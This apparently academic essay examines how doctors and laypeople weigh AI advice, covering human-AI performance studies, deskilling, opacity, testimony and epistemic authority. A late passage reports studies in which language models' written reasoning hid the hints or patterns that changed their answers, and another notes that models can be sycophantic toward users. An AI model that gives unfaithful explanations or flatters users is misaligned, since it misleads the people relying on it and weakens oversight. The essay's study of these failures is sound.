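Experts relied on advice less than lay people did in an experiment where 70 American national security professionals and 301 members of the public made forecasts. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. This is weak evidence that experts lose accuracy by ignoring advice, because there were only three forecasts and the advice was badly wrong on one of them. But it suggests that doctors may respond to a program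 quite differently from the students in most of these experiments.

### Better than a person, worse than the machine

If people follow a machine's bad advice and reject its good advice, the person and machine together might do worse than either alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

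They distinguished two standards for success. A person and an AI working together achieve *augmentation* if they do better than the person alone, and *synergy* only if they also do better than the AI alone. A doctor who is right in 70 per cent of cases alone, and in 80 per cent with a program's help, has benefited from it. But if the program alone is right in 90 per cent, her involvement has made the outcome worse.

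On average the experiments found augmentation but no synergy. The pairs scored 0.64 standard deviations above people working alone, which would put the average pair ahead of roughly three-quarters of them. They scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever was better, the person or the AI. One set of experiments, which used the same design for different tasks, shows how much depends on the person's own ability:

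| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks. People who knew something about birds used its advice to outperform it, while people who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews made its results worse. The same pattern held across the whole collection. When the person was better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

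Synergy is a demanding standard because it compares the pair with whichever member did better alone. The researchers knew which member that was, but a hospital has to choose between them in advance. The higher of two measured scores also tends to be partly due to luck. Where the law requires a person to decide, it may be more useful to compare the pair with that person working alone.

More recent AI has not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which produces text or images. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison.

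### When the doctor and the model disagree

*AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models as a source of medical second opinions, reviews three randomised trials with doctors. In the first, by Goh and colleagues in 2024, 50 doctors worked through written cases, and half of them could consult GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it. In the second trial, on how to manage patients, GPT-4 improved doctors' scores, but they took longer and did no better than GPT-4 alone.

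The third trial, which Everett, Bunning and colleagues published in 2026, arranged the exchange more carefully. The doctor and the model assessed each case separately, and the model then summarised where they agreed and differed. Seventy clinicians took part. Those who saw the model's opinion first averaged 85 per cent, and those who gave their own first averaged 82. The average with conventional resources was 75. The model alone scored 90 per cent, which did not differ significantly from the average of either group that used it.

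These averages don't show who was right when a doctor and the model disagreed. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, counted the disagreements. Forty-six doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. After each question, they saw the answer chosen by CORA, a language-model system, and the passages it had cited from medical texts. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

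The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. In 219 of the 736 decisions, one of the two was right at first and the other wrong. CORA was the one who was right in 171 of these, and the doctor in 48. What the doctors did next depended heavily on the citations:

| Doctor's view of the citations | CORA right, doctor wrong | Doctor then changed to the right answer | Doctor right, CORA wrong | Doctor then kept the right answer |
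|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA | 121 | 93 (77%) | 23 | 8 (35%) |
| None supports CORA | 50 | 17 (34%) | 25 | 23 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues stress the danger shown in the top row, where doctors gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. A passage about the right disease or drug may look like support without showing that the answer is correct.

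In the bottom row, where CORA gave no supporting citation, the doctors rejected 23 of its 25 wrong answers, but they also rejected 33 of its 50 correct ones. Had they always followed CORA in these disagreements, they would have been right in 50 of the 75 cases instead of 40. The lack of a citation was a warning sign, because CORA's advantage was smaller without one, but CORA's answer was still more likely to be right than the doctor's. Over the whole experiment, doctors who always followed CORA would have scored about 87.5 per cent.

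This is the difficulty with overriding a formula, measured here in trained doctors using a language model. The study was limited to exam questions, each with one correct answer and no patient to examine. No group of doctors reconsidered their answers without CORA, so a second look may have helped on its own. Only 48 decisions tested whether doctors could resist bad advice. However, CORA used a fairly weak model, and the same system did better on the question bank with GPT-5.

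### Advice that looks like reasoning

CORA showed doctors an answer and its sources. Many language models now also show users a "chain of thought" (the text a model generates before its final answer) or a summary of it. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that this display encourages people to defer to the model for bad reasons.

Lack and colleagues argue that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the system seem able to think through a problem. This alone doesn't make people defer, since we wouldn't take advice on a drug dose from just anyone who can think. People defer when they also believe that the system knows more than they do. The displayed reasoning then seems to show expert judgement, even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Lack and colleagues conclude that developers and teachers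 should actively discourage users from asking models for reasons.

Their paper is an argument, not an experiment, so it has no cases in which to count who was right. They accept that displaying reasoning does not necessarily increase deference. The evidence they review is on related questions. In one experiment, people placed more trust in answers that came with citations, even randomly chosen ones. In another, explanations made members of the public more prone to automation bias when judging skin conditions, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

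Their recommendation goes further than this evidence supports. A stated reason can help a doctor notice a wrong fact about her patient, as MYCIN's explanations could, even if the reason played no part in the model's computation. Their argument is stronger when the user can't check anything and can judge the text only by its fluency.

### Loss of skill

In all of these experiments, people had acquired their skills without the machine. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that such skills decay when people stop using them, so an operator who has only monitored a process may be out of practice when she has to take over.

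Budzyń and colleagues found signs of this in 2025 among Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. Four centres had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the system in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent.

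The drop is large for such a short period, and the 19 doctors were highly experienced. But the researchers did not assign patients or doctors at random. The patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second, so we can't be certain how much skill the doctors lost. Nobody has shown how long such a loss would last.

If the effect is real, a doctor can lose skill by relying on a program. She then has more reason to follow it, because her own record is worse, even though the program hasn't improved. She is also less able to notice its mistakes or to manage when it breaks down.

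### Which remedies work

Asking people to answer before they see the advice at least makes them form their own view. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021, along with other ways of making people stop and think, such as having them wait for the advice. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did, but people liked them less. The benefit is less clear for doctors. Everett's clinicians did no better when they answered first, and Chanda's doctors, who always answered first, still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted.

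Explanations have a mixed record. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians cases of sudden breathing failure, some with advice from an AI model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The clinicians' accuracy was 73 per cent without advice and fell by 11.3 points with the biased advice. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two falls was not statistically significant.

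Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference across their collection of experiments. Their 2026 analysis linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but it compared different experiments, so other differences between them may be responsible. The explanations may also have simply made people follow the advice more often. If a system is usually right, this raises their average score even if they get no better at spotting its errors. Experimenters can detect this only by counting responses to good and bad advice separately, as Chanda and colleagues did.

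Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis either. This is not very surprising, because a doctor who reads that a program is 70 per cent sure still has to know how often she would be right in such a case, and most doctors have no record of that.

People can also rely too little on machine advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing only small changes also limits the harm a bad one can do. This approach suits numerical forecasts better than yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to prescribe antibiotics, which can't be adjusted slightly.

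Dividing the work between a person and a machine may be more promising than asking the person to check all of it. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis did this, too few to show a clear benefit, but in the 2026 analysis it was associated with better results by both standards. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, which Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025, used AI in this way for half of about 106,000 women. The AI scored each X-ray for risk, and the radiologists could see the score. Two radiologists read the X-rays with the highest scores, and one read the rest. For the other women, two radiologists read every X-ray without AI. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, with 44 per cent fewer readings and hardly any more false alarms.

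### Clearly better than humans, or not used

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that no remedy can make people good supervisors of a machine that is nearly always right. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can't keep watching closely for errors that hardly ever occur.
2. The more reliable a system is, the more its supervisor trusts it and the less she checks.
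3. This affects experts as well as novices, and training does little to prevent it.
4. A system that is good but not good enough to be left alone is therefore dangerous, because the person who is supposed to catch its errors has stopped looking.
5. So in high-stakes work, people should generally not use such a system unless it is clearly better than a human at the task.

Once a system is that good, it matters much less whether the supervisor pays attention. Zerilli and colleagues recommend splitting large decisions into parts, so that machines take over only the parts they do better and people have real work on the rest. They also allow, with great caution, some plainly unreliable tools, because people stay alert when using them.

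Vaccaro and colleagues found the best partnerships where the AI was worse than the person, which seems to count against a rule that such tools should stay out of use. Zerilli could appeal to the exception and reply that the bird-watchers stayed alert because the AI was often wrong. But this reply makes the rule less useful to a hospital, which would have to know whether a tool was wrong often enough to keep its doctors alert.

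The rule also compares a careless supervisor with an ideal one, but the real alternative is often a person with no help. Skitka's students missed events because of their aid but still did better overall with it. In Sweden, screening with AI found more cancers, even though radiologists could have become complacent about X-rays with low scores. Keeping a useful tool out of a hospital can also lead to deaths. Zerilli's best answer is that most experiments are short, and complacency may grow over months of good advice. The Polish colonoscopies partly support that worry, but they concern a loss of skill rather than attention.

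Another difficulty is that a program can be better than doctors on average and still do worse on patients with a rare condition. Leaving those patients to doctors would solve this if someone could identify them beforehand, but often nobody knows which they are until the program has failed on them.

A program that was clearly better when a hospital bought it may not stay that way, as MYCIN's outdated rules showed. Someone still has to check it, and Zerilli et al. argue that this person will probably stop paying attention. One method they mention is the catch trial, a deliberate error that tests whether the supervisor is still looking. Airport security does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. A hospital could do the same with a program's advice, provided it told the doctor about each false recommendation before she could act on it.

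## Whether an opaque system is an instrument, a witness or an authority, from 2004

A catch trial can show whether a doctor is still paying attention, but attention is useful only if she has something to check. A doctor using MYCIN could ask for the rule behind a question and disagree with that rule. A learned system turns its input into an answer using millions or billions of numbers set during training, and a doctor can't learn anything about her patient by reading them.

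Scientists had already met this problem with computer simulations, which often involve far more steps than anyone can follow. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called it epistemic opacity in *Extending Ourselves* (2004), a book about computational methods in science.

### Opaque to whom?

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) quote Humphreys's definition of opacity. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which Durán and Formanek take to be the steps that would justify the result. A process is *essentially* opaque to her if she could never know them all, given the kind of creature she is.

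A person may not know the steps behind a system's answer because she has no access to them, or because she can't check them all in the time she has. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis had no access to COMPAS's method, which its developer could have published. A company that publishes every number in a language model gives everyone access, but nobody can check the billions of multiplications behind a single answer.

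Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, restates the idea in terms of the person responsible for the decision, who can't follow the steps in time to make it. On this version, opacity may depend partly on how much time and effort it takes to follow the steps. A research team might work out a good deal about how a network reached one diagnosis if it had a year, but a doctor who has to start antibiotics within the hour can't wait for that.

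*In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) points out that human minds are also often opaque to each other in this sense, and sometimes to themselves. The Dreyfuses' expert driver, for example, can't list the steps that led her to slow down. So opacity alone is a poor reason to prefer a colleague's opinion to a machine's.

### Trusting a result without following the steps

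If people could believe only results whose steps they had checked, scientists would have to give up most of what they have learned from simulations. Durán and Formanek propose a different standard, computational reliabilism. It adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. The person drinking the coffee doesn't need to know how the machine works.

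Bishop and Trout had defended prediction formulas in much the same way. But Durán and Formanek ask for more than Goldman, whose theory requires only that the process be reliable, even if the believer has no reason to think so. They require researchers who call a simulation reliable to be able to explain why and to defend the methods they used to find out.

Durán and Formanek list four grounds for calling an opaque system reliable. The first is testing, which includes verification (checking that the program correctly carries out the mathematical model) and validation (comparing its results with real-world measurements). The second is robustness, when models built in different ways give the same result. They cite two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and the other of whole populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although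 the second predicted that 5 to 10 per cent more of the population would be affected. The third ground is the past successes and failures of the techniques involved. The fourth is the knowledge of experts, who can judge whether the assumptions and results are plausible. They consider expert knowledge rather weak by itself, though they think climate science has to rely on it heavily because data are scarce.

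They were writing about simulations, whose equations scientists usually choose. Some of these grounds are weaker for a learned system. Engineers can verify that the code runs correctly, but they can't verify the network against the function it was supposed to learn, because nobody wrote that function down in advance. Agreement between two language models is weaker evidence than agreement between the flu simulations if both models learned from much the same text. Experts can reject an absurd answer, but they may also reject a correct one that surprises them, as Chanda's doctors did. Trust in a learned system therefore has to rest mostly on validation.

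Validation has to start from something people already trust. A hospital might test a program against specialists' diagnoses, for example, though some of those will be wrong. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reliable methods ends, or measure how much reliability each ground adds. I would not hold the first limitation against them, since it is an old problem for every theory of knowledge, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a program would find it useful to know how much each ground adds.

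### The system as an instrument

A good record may justify believing a system's output, but it doesn't settle what kind of source the system is. The simplest view is that it is an instrument, like a thermometer. A doctor relies on a thermometer because its maker calibrated it against known temperatures. If it shows 25°C for a patient who is sitting up and talking, she concludes that it is broken, not that it has lied to her or let her down. On this view, a doctor using an AI system needs to know what its output measures, whether anyone has calibrated it on patients like hers, and when someone last checked it.

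Alvarado (2023), in *AI as an Epistemic Technology*, argues that AI is a technology made specifically for gaining knowledge. People design it for inquiry, and it performs operations such as prediction and analysis on data. A drug may also help a doctor, but it works by changing the patient's body chemistry. Alvarado concludes that if AI deserves any trust, it is only the kind we place in a source of information, and he leaves open whether it deserves any. He also warns that good reasons to trust a method don't automatically carry over to a new technology derived from it. A hospital that has validated a program for reading X-rays should therefore test it again after the supplier retrains it.

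In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that opaque AI is a problem for philosophers' usual explanation of how scientists can depend on work they can't check. The explanation is that scientists trust one another, and only someone who can be held accountable is a suitable object of trust. An opaque AI system isn't accountable, and there may be no scientist who understands what it has learned. Hardwig's physicists could at least assume that one of the 99 authors knew where each number came from.

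*Of Opaque Oracles* replies that people can rely on an opaque system without this kind of trust. Its example is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. In 2020 AlphaFold2 entered a competition whose organisers had collected protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. The organisers could compare its predictions with the measurements, whether or not anyone understood the network. This is how one would test an instrument, and it answers Koskinen well where such measurements exist. It helps less with a question such as whether a frail patient should have an operation, because nobody can look up the right answer afterwards.

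Learned systems also do more than ordinary instruments because they make inferences that used to be part of scientists' own reasoning, as Žliobaitė (2026) points out in *AI in Science*. A thermometer measures temperature, which exists whether or not anyone has defined a fever. But a program that reports a 30 per cent chance of sepsis has learned from cases that people labelled as sepsis, so its output depends partly on what they counted as sepsis.

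### The system as a witness

A language model's answer doesn't look much like a reading on a dial. When a colleague tells a doctor that a patient has no allergies, she gives the doctor evidence and also vouches for the claim. The doctor can ask her how she knows, and can blame her if she was careless. A language model can produce the same sentence, which raises the question of whether anyone has then told the doctor anything.

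*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) argues that a machine's output isn't testimony unless a human being takes responsibility for it. The paper combines the widely held view that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do with the philosopher Robert Brandom's claim that to assert something is to take responsibility for defending it with reasons and acting accordingly. Brandom gives the example of a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't try to leave. The child has said the right words without understanding what they commit her to. If asserting something requires responsibility and machines can't have it, then machines can't assert anything, and so they can't testify.

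Brandom also imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, a listener can infer that something red is nearby, just as she could from a light sensor. But the parrot is only labelling things, because it doesn't grasp that whatever is red is also coloured and not green. Sparrow and Flenady think AI is in the same position. They accept that ChatGPT can often say what follows from something being red, but object that it can't stop at a red light or be held responsible for failing to. Driverless cars now stop at red lights, so the first objection looks weak, but the objection about responsibility doesn't depend on what the machine can do.

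Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's output gives people no reason to believe anything until a person vouches for it. A doctor who has compared a program's answers with laboratory results 1,000 times surely has a reason to believe the next one, even if the program's manufacturer has gone out of business, but Sparrow and Flenady would say that she is now the one vouching for it. They also allow people to vouch for a machine they can't explain, if someone with a record of sound judgement has watched it work reliably over time. So they needn't disagree with Durán and Formanek about which outputs are likely to be true, because their argument is about who has to answer for the false ones.

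The user therefore needs to find out who has vouched for the system and for what. Usually somebody has, such as a manufacturer or regulator, so people seldom notice the gap. If nobody has, a doctor who repeats the machine's claim to a patient is making it on her own authority. Sparrow and Flenady worry that institutions will hold people responsible for claims they had no way to verify. This would be unfair for the same reasons as blaming the Patriot operators.

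*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) suggests treating AI systems *as if* they were human witnesses, without claiming that they are. Suppose a doctor has to choose between two programs that disagree. If they were human experts, she would look at their track records, possible biases and what other experts think. Bell argues that she can do the same with the programs, because these things matter for the same reason in both cases.

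The comparison is useful as long as the doctor watches for differences that affect the particular question. Bell mentions that language models can be sycophantic, or tend to agree with the user. If a doctor types "I think this is viral, do you agree?", a "yes" may therefore be much weaker support than the same answer from a blunt colleague.

### The system as an authority

Neither model fully describes someone consulting a source that knows far more than she does. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) uses a definition of epistemic authority from the philosopher Christoph Jäger. Roughly, a source is an authority for someone on a subject if it is able and prepared to help her reach the truth because it is much better placed than she is, and she correctly believes this. Authority is therefore relative to the person. The same diagnostic program may be an authority for a medical student but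 not for a professor of infectious disease.

Lange thinks some AI systems may qualify as authorities, because they already give useful advice and outperform people in certain areas. But on the usual view, an authority has to know or understand more than other people, and a language model arguably doesn't know anything, since knowing requires believing. As Mizrahi (2025) explains in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, the philosopher Rico Hauswald saw three options: deny that language models are authorities, accept that they have beliefs, or revise the usual view. He proposed the third. On his account, deferring to a language model means treating its outputs as signs of the truth strong enough to justify believing what they suggest.

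Bell objects that Hauswald's account makes a tree's rings an authority on its age. The rings are reliable signs of the tree's age, and anyone who counts them properly should believe the result, but it seems odd to call this deferring to the tree. Hauswald could accept that it is deference, but this would leave little difference between an authority and a good instrument. A better reply might be that tree rings answer only one question, while an authority can help with whatever the person needs to know about a subject. That would bring his account closer to Jäger's.

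Mizrahi also objects that language models can't take responsibility for their outputs, which is Sparrow and Flenady's point again, and that they are "bullshit machines". Philosophers use "bullshit" for talk produced without concern for whether it is true. Hauswald's response in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective is titled *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*, which is a fair question. We are right to distrust a person who doesn't care about the truth, because such a person will usually say many false things. But a thermometer has no concern for truth either, and we can find out whether to trust it by checking its readings.

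Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that accuracy cannot make an AI system an expert, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that such systems lack. According to a summary from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, they allow AI only a weak kind of authority, in certain contexts. But they think a person who has learned to use a system well can form a "hybrid" expert with it, and that this hybrid can have real authority.

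Experiments on people working with AI give some reason for caution about this attractive idea. When the AI was better than the person, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. A patient who wanted the most accurate diagnosis would then have reason to prefer the program's answer to the joint answer of doctor and program. Ferrario and colleagues can reply that the people in those experiments hadn't learned to use the system well, but then someone needs a way to tell which doctors have learned to.

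The philosopher Boisseau argued in 2026 that comparing AI to human experts is a mistake. Majszak and Sartori (2026) respond in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that the comparison was meant to prove only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that "scientific instrument" and "expert" needn't exclude each other. This seems right, since a hospital can calibrate a program like an instrument and a junior doctor can still follow it because it is better placed to judge than she is.

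### Correlations and causes

Another argument published in 2026 is that medical AI should remain a tool. On this view, doctors' authority comes from the scientific method behind their practice, which is used to look for causes, whereas medical AI finds statistical correlations. AI should therefore remain under the authority of medical practice until medicine can accommodate this difference.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes how researchers in the 1990s trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One program, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide who could safely go home would have put them in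 danger. A neural network was the most accurate program, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see.

Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have revealed the problem, because its predictions would have been correct. Its good record at predicting deaths under existing care didn't show whether it could decide who needed that care.

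The argument is less convincing as a general rule. The philosopher Alex London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Alvarado answers that a patient may accept an unexplained treatment, but a doctor who consults a radiologist expects reasons. Still, doctors can find out that a treatment works without knowing how, by giving it to some patients at random and comparing the results, and they can test a program the same way. The AI tested this way in the Swedish breast-screening trial proved useful even though it had only learned correlations.

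### Language models and the missing domain

Most of these arguments depend on the system having a particular job. An X-ray program comes with a description of the images it can read, and a doctor who gives it a photograph of a rash is solely at fault. Lange holds that people should not simply defer to a system on a question outside its validated domain, which is the range of questions it has been tested on. A general-purpose language model answers questions about meningitis, contract law and medieval poetry in the same confident prose, but it has no validated domain covering all of them.

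An average score on a large test can't fill this gap, because it doesn't show how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a separate measure of this. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

To see why this rate matters to a user, imagine two models that each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Their accuracy scores are identical, but one has a hallucination rate of 59 per cent and the other a rate of 4 per cent:

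| | Rate of 59% | Rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 236 | 16 |
| Declined to answer | 164 | 384 |
| **Share of answers given that are correct** | **72%** | **97%** |

A user who has received an answer needs the figure in the bottom row, which she can't work out from the accuracy score alone. That figure is also an average over all kinds of question. Suppose she asks about a rare disease, and each model can correctly answer only 200 of 1,000 questions like hers. If their hallucination rates stay the same, an answer from the first model is only 30 per cent likely to be correct, and one from the second 86 per cent, though the answers may be worded as confidently as before.

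A low hallucination rate isn't enough either, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and be useless. A doctor also may not know which group of questions to judge the model by. A question about antibiotics for an elderly patient with failing kidneys is also a question about antibiotics for the elderly, about antibiotics in general and about medicine, and the model may have a different record on each.

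A hospital can partly solve this by limiting what the model is used for. It could fix the model version, instructions and reference texts, test this setup on several hundred of its own questions about antibiotics, and tell doctors to use it only for questions of that kind. The setup would then be much more like a calibrated instrument, as long as the hospital repeated the test whenever the supplier changed the model. A doctor who opens a general chatbot on her phone has no such test to rely on. Chatbots often come with a warning to check important answers, so she can hardly claim that the company vouched for the answer she got.

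### What a generated explanation is worth

She can ask the model for its reasons. The BMJ's *Are 'AI doctors' becoming more transparent than human ones?* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of transparency. Language models that write out their reasoning offer "reasoning transparency", because they can explain the steps and considerations behind an answer in ordinary language. They don't offer mechanistic transparency, which would show how the system works inside.

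The model's written reasons at least give the doctor something to check. Suppose the model diagnoses a viral infection and cites a normal white-cell count. The doctor can look up the count and, if it is normal, consider whether that makes bacterial meningitis unlikely.

The reasons a language model gives are much weaker evidence of what led to its answer than MYCIN's explanations were. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions in which the correct option was always "A". The models became more likely to choose "A" on the next question, even when it was wrong, and their plausible justifications almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time,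 and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Newer models have replaced both and may do better or worse.

People aren't always good at explaining their own choices either. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the one on the far right. When asked why, they cited the stockings' quality, and nearly all denied that position had affected them. So a doctor shouldn't treat a colleague's explanation as a perfect record of the colleague's reasoning. But she knows roughly what tends to sway her colleagues, and has much less experience of what sways a language model.

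She can sometimes find out by experiment. Suppose the notes she pasted in include the family doctor's remark "probably viral", which the model's explanation doesn't mention. She can delete the remark and ask again. If the model now diagnoses bacterial meningitis, the remark may have mattered more than the white-cell count. She would need to try each version several times, because the same notes can produce different answers.

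## How much weight machine advice should get, from 2012

A doctor can have good evidence that a program is more reliable than she is and still disagree with it about a particular patient. She could drop her own opinion and adopt the program's, which philosophers call preemption. Or she could treat the program's opinion as strong evidence and weigh it with everything else she knows, which they call the total evidence view. Most of the arguments for each option come from the debate about human experts that followed Linda Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority* (2012).

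### The track-record argument

Zagzebski took the idea of preemption from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law who wrote about political authority. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains it with the example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver may also be in a hurry or worried about getting a ticket, but she doesn't weigh these considerations alongside the law when deciding to stop.

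Zagzebski applied this to belief. On her view, an authority's belief replaces a person's other reasons for and against believing the same thing. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she says this is justified when the person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth and avoid error by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself. Zagzebski counts satellite navigation systems as authorities, though she thinks trust between people adds something these systems lack.

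Her main argument comes from Raz, who imagined someone taking advice on whether to sell shares. It works just as well for a diagnosis. Suppose a program is right about 90 per cent of patients and a doctor about 70 per cent, and each has to say whether the patient has a certain disease. Suppose too that their mistakes are independent, so the program is no more likely to be wrong about the patients the doctor gets wrong. For 1,000 patients, the results would be:

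| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Program right** | 630 | 270 |
| **Program wrong** | 70 | 30 |

The doctor and the program disagree about 340 patients. If she has no special insight into which disagreements the program gets right, she can match its record of 900 correct answers only by following it every time. If she follows it in only half of the disagreements, she is right 800 times.

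Zagzebski also cites experiments in which people and rats had to predict whether a light would flash red or green. When the light is green 75 per cent of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75 per cent of the time. People tend to choose green on about 75 per cent of trials and red on the rest, so they are right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

The argument works for selling shares, where the only choices are to sell or not. But Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, points out that a person forming a belief can also suspend judgement. In the example above, a doctor who always believes the program has 100 false beliefs. If she believes it only when her own judgement agrees, she has 30 false beliefs, 630 true ones and no opinion about the other 340 patients. Keren accepts that authorities can preempt our reasons, but he denies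 that the track-record argument shows it.

Zagzebski replied that an authority can suspend judgement too, and that a person should then do the same. She added that how often to suspend judgement depends on how much one cares about avoiding falsehood compared with gaining truth. This doesn't fully answer Keren, because even a cautious authority's mistakes may be concentrated in the cases where a fairly competent person disagrees. Keren's point also has a practical use. When a doctor and the program disagree, she can often order another test if the disease is slow, though she may not be able to put off treating meningitis.

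### Weighing all the evidence

Lackey thinks people should always treat experts as advisers. Jurors, for example, hear experts from both sides and have to weigh what they say. She argues that the track-record argument supports following the better source but doesn't support ignoring one's own reasons. If the doctor gives the program's verdict so much weight that it always outweighs her own reasons, she will be right 900 times without having ignored those reasons. If she follows it except when she *knows* it is wrong, she will be right more than 900 times.

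Preemption also seems to leave people defenceless when an authority says something absurd. Zagzebski considered a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life, and replied that such advice can give the patient reason to stop believing that the physician is an authority. Lackey objects that the patient can recognise the advice as absurd only by using other things she knows, which preemption doesn't allow. Lackey also worries about people who never notice the absurdity, such as members of a church whose trusted pastor tells them that women are morally inferior to men.

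Christoph Jäger, whose definition of authority Lange uses, raised a different problem in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). He thinks preemption gives especially bad results when the person and the authority already agree. A doctor who has diagnosed pneumonia from an X-ray would have to stop basing her belief on the X-ray once a program confirmed the diagnosis. If the program turned out to be faulty, she would have given up good evidence for bad. Lackey similarly warns that someone who has relied entirely on an authority may never have gathered any evidence of her own.

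Lackey also expects something of the expert. She imagines an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. Matilda missed the test results and is repeating what a competent colleague briefly told her. Lackey accepts that Matilda may know the diagnosis is correct, but argues that she shouldn't simply assert it, because she can't answer the patient's questions. A doctor who passes on an opaque program's diagnosis is in much the same position. She could avoid the problem by telling the patient where the diagnosis came from and what she can't explain, though he might reasonably want to talk to someone who can explain it.

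### A narrower kind of preemption

Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defends a limited form of preemption. He argues that once an expert has given a verdict, a layperson's own reasons no longer count as evidence, because the expert has normally already considered them and is better at judging what they show. He compares this to learning that a red lamp is shining on objects that look red. They still look red, but their appearance, however vivid, is no longer evidence of their colour.

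This covers only reasons within the expert's field, and only when the layperson has no grounds to think the expert lacks them. A patient can reject the 4,000 pills because she knows that other doctors never prescribe nearly that many. She can reject a calculator's claim that 2 + 2 = 5 because she knows what mathematicians agree on. She doesn't have to trust her own medical knowledge or arithmetic in either case. Professor X's broken leg is not a problem either, because the formula didn't include it.

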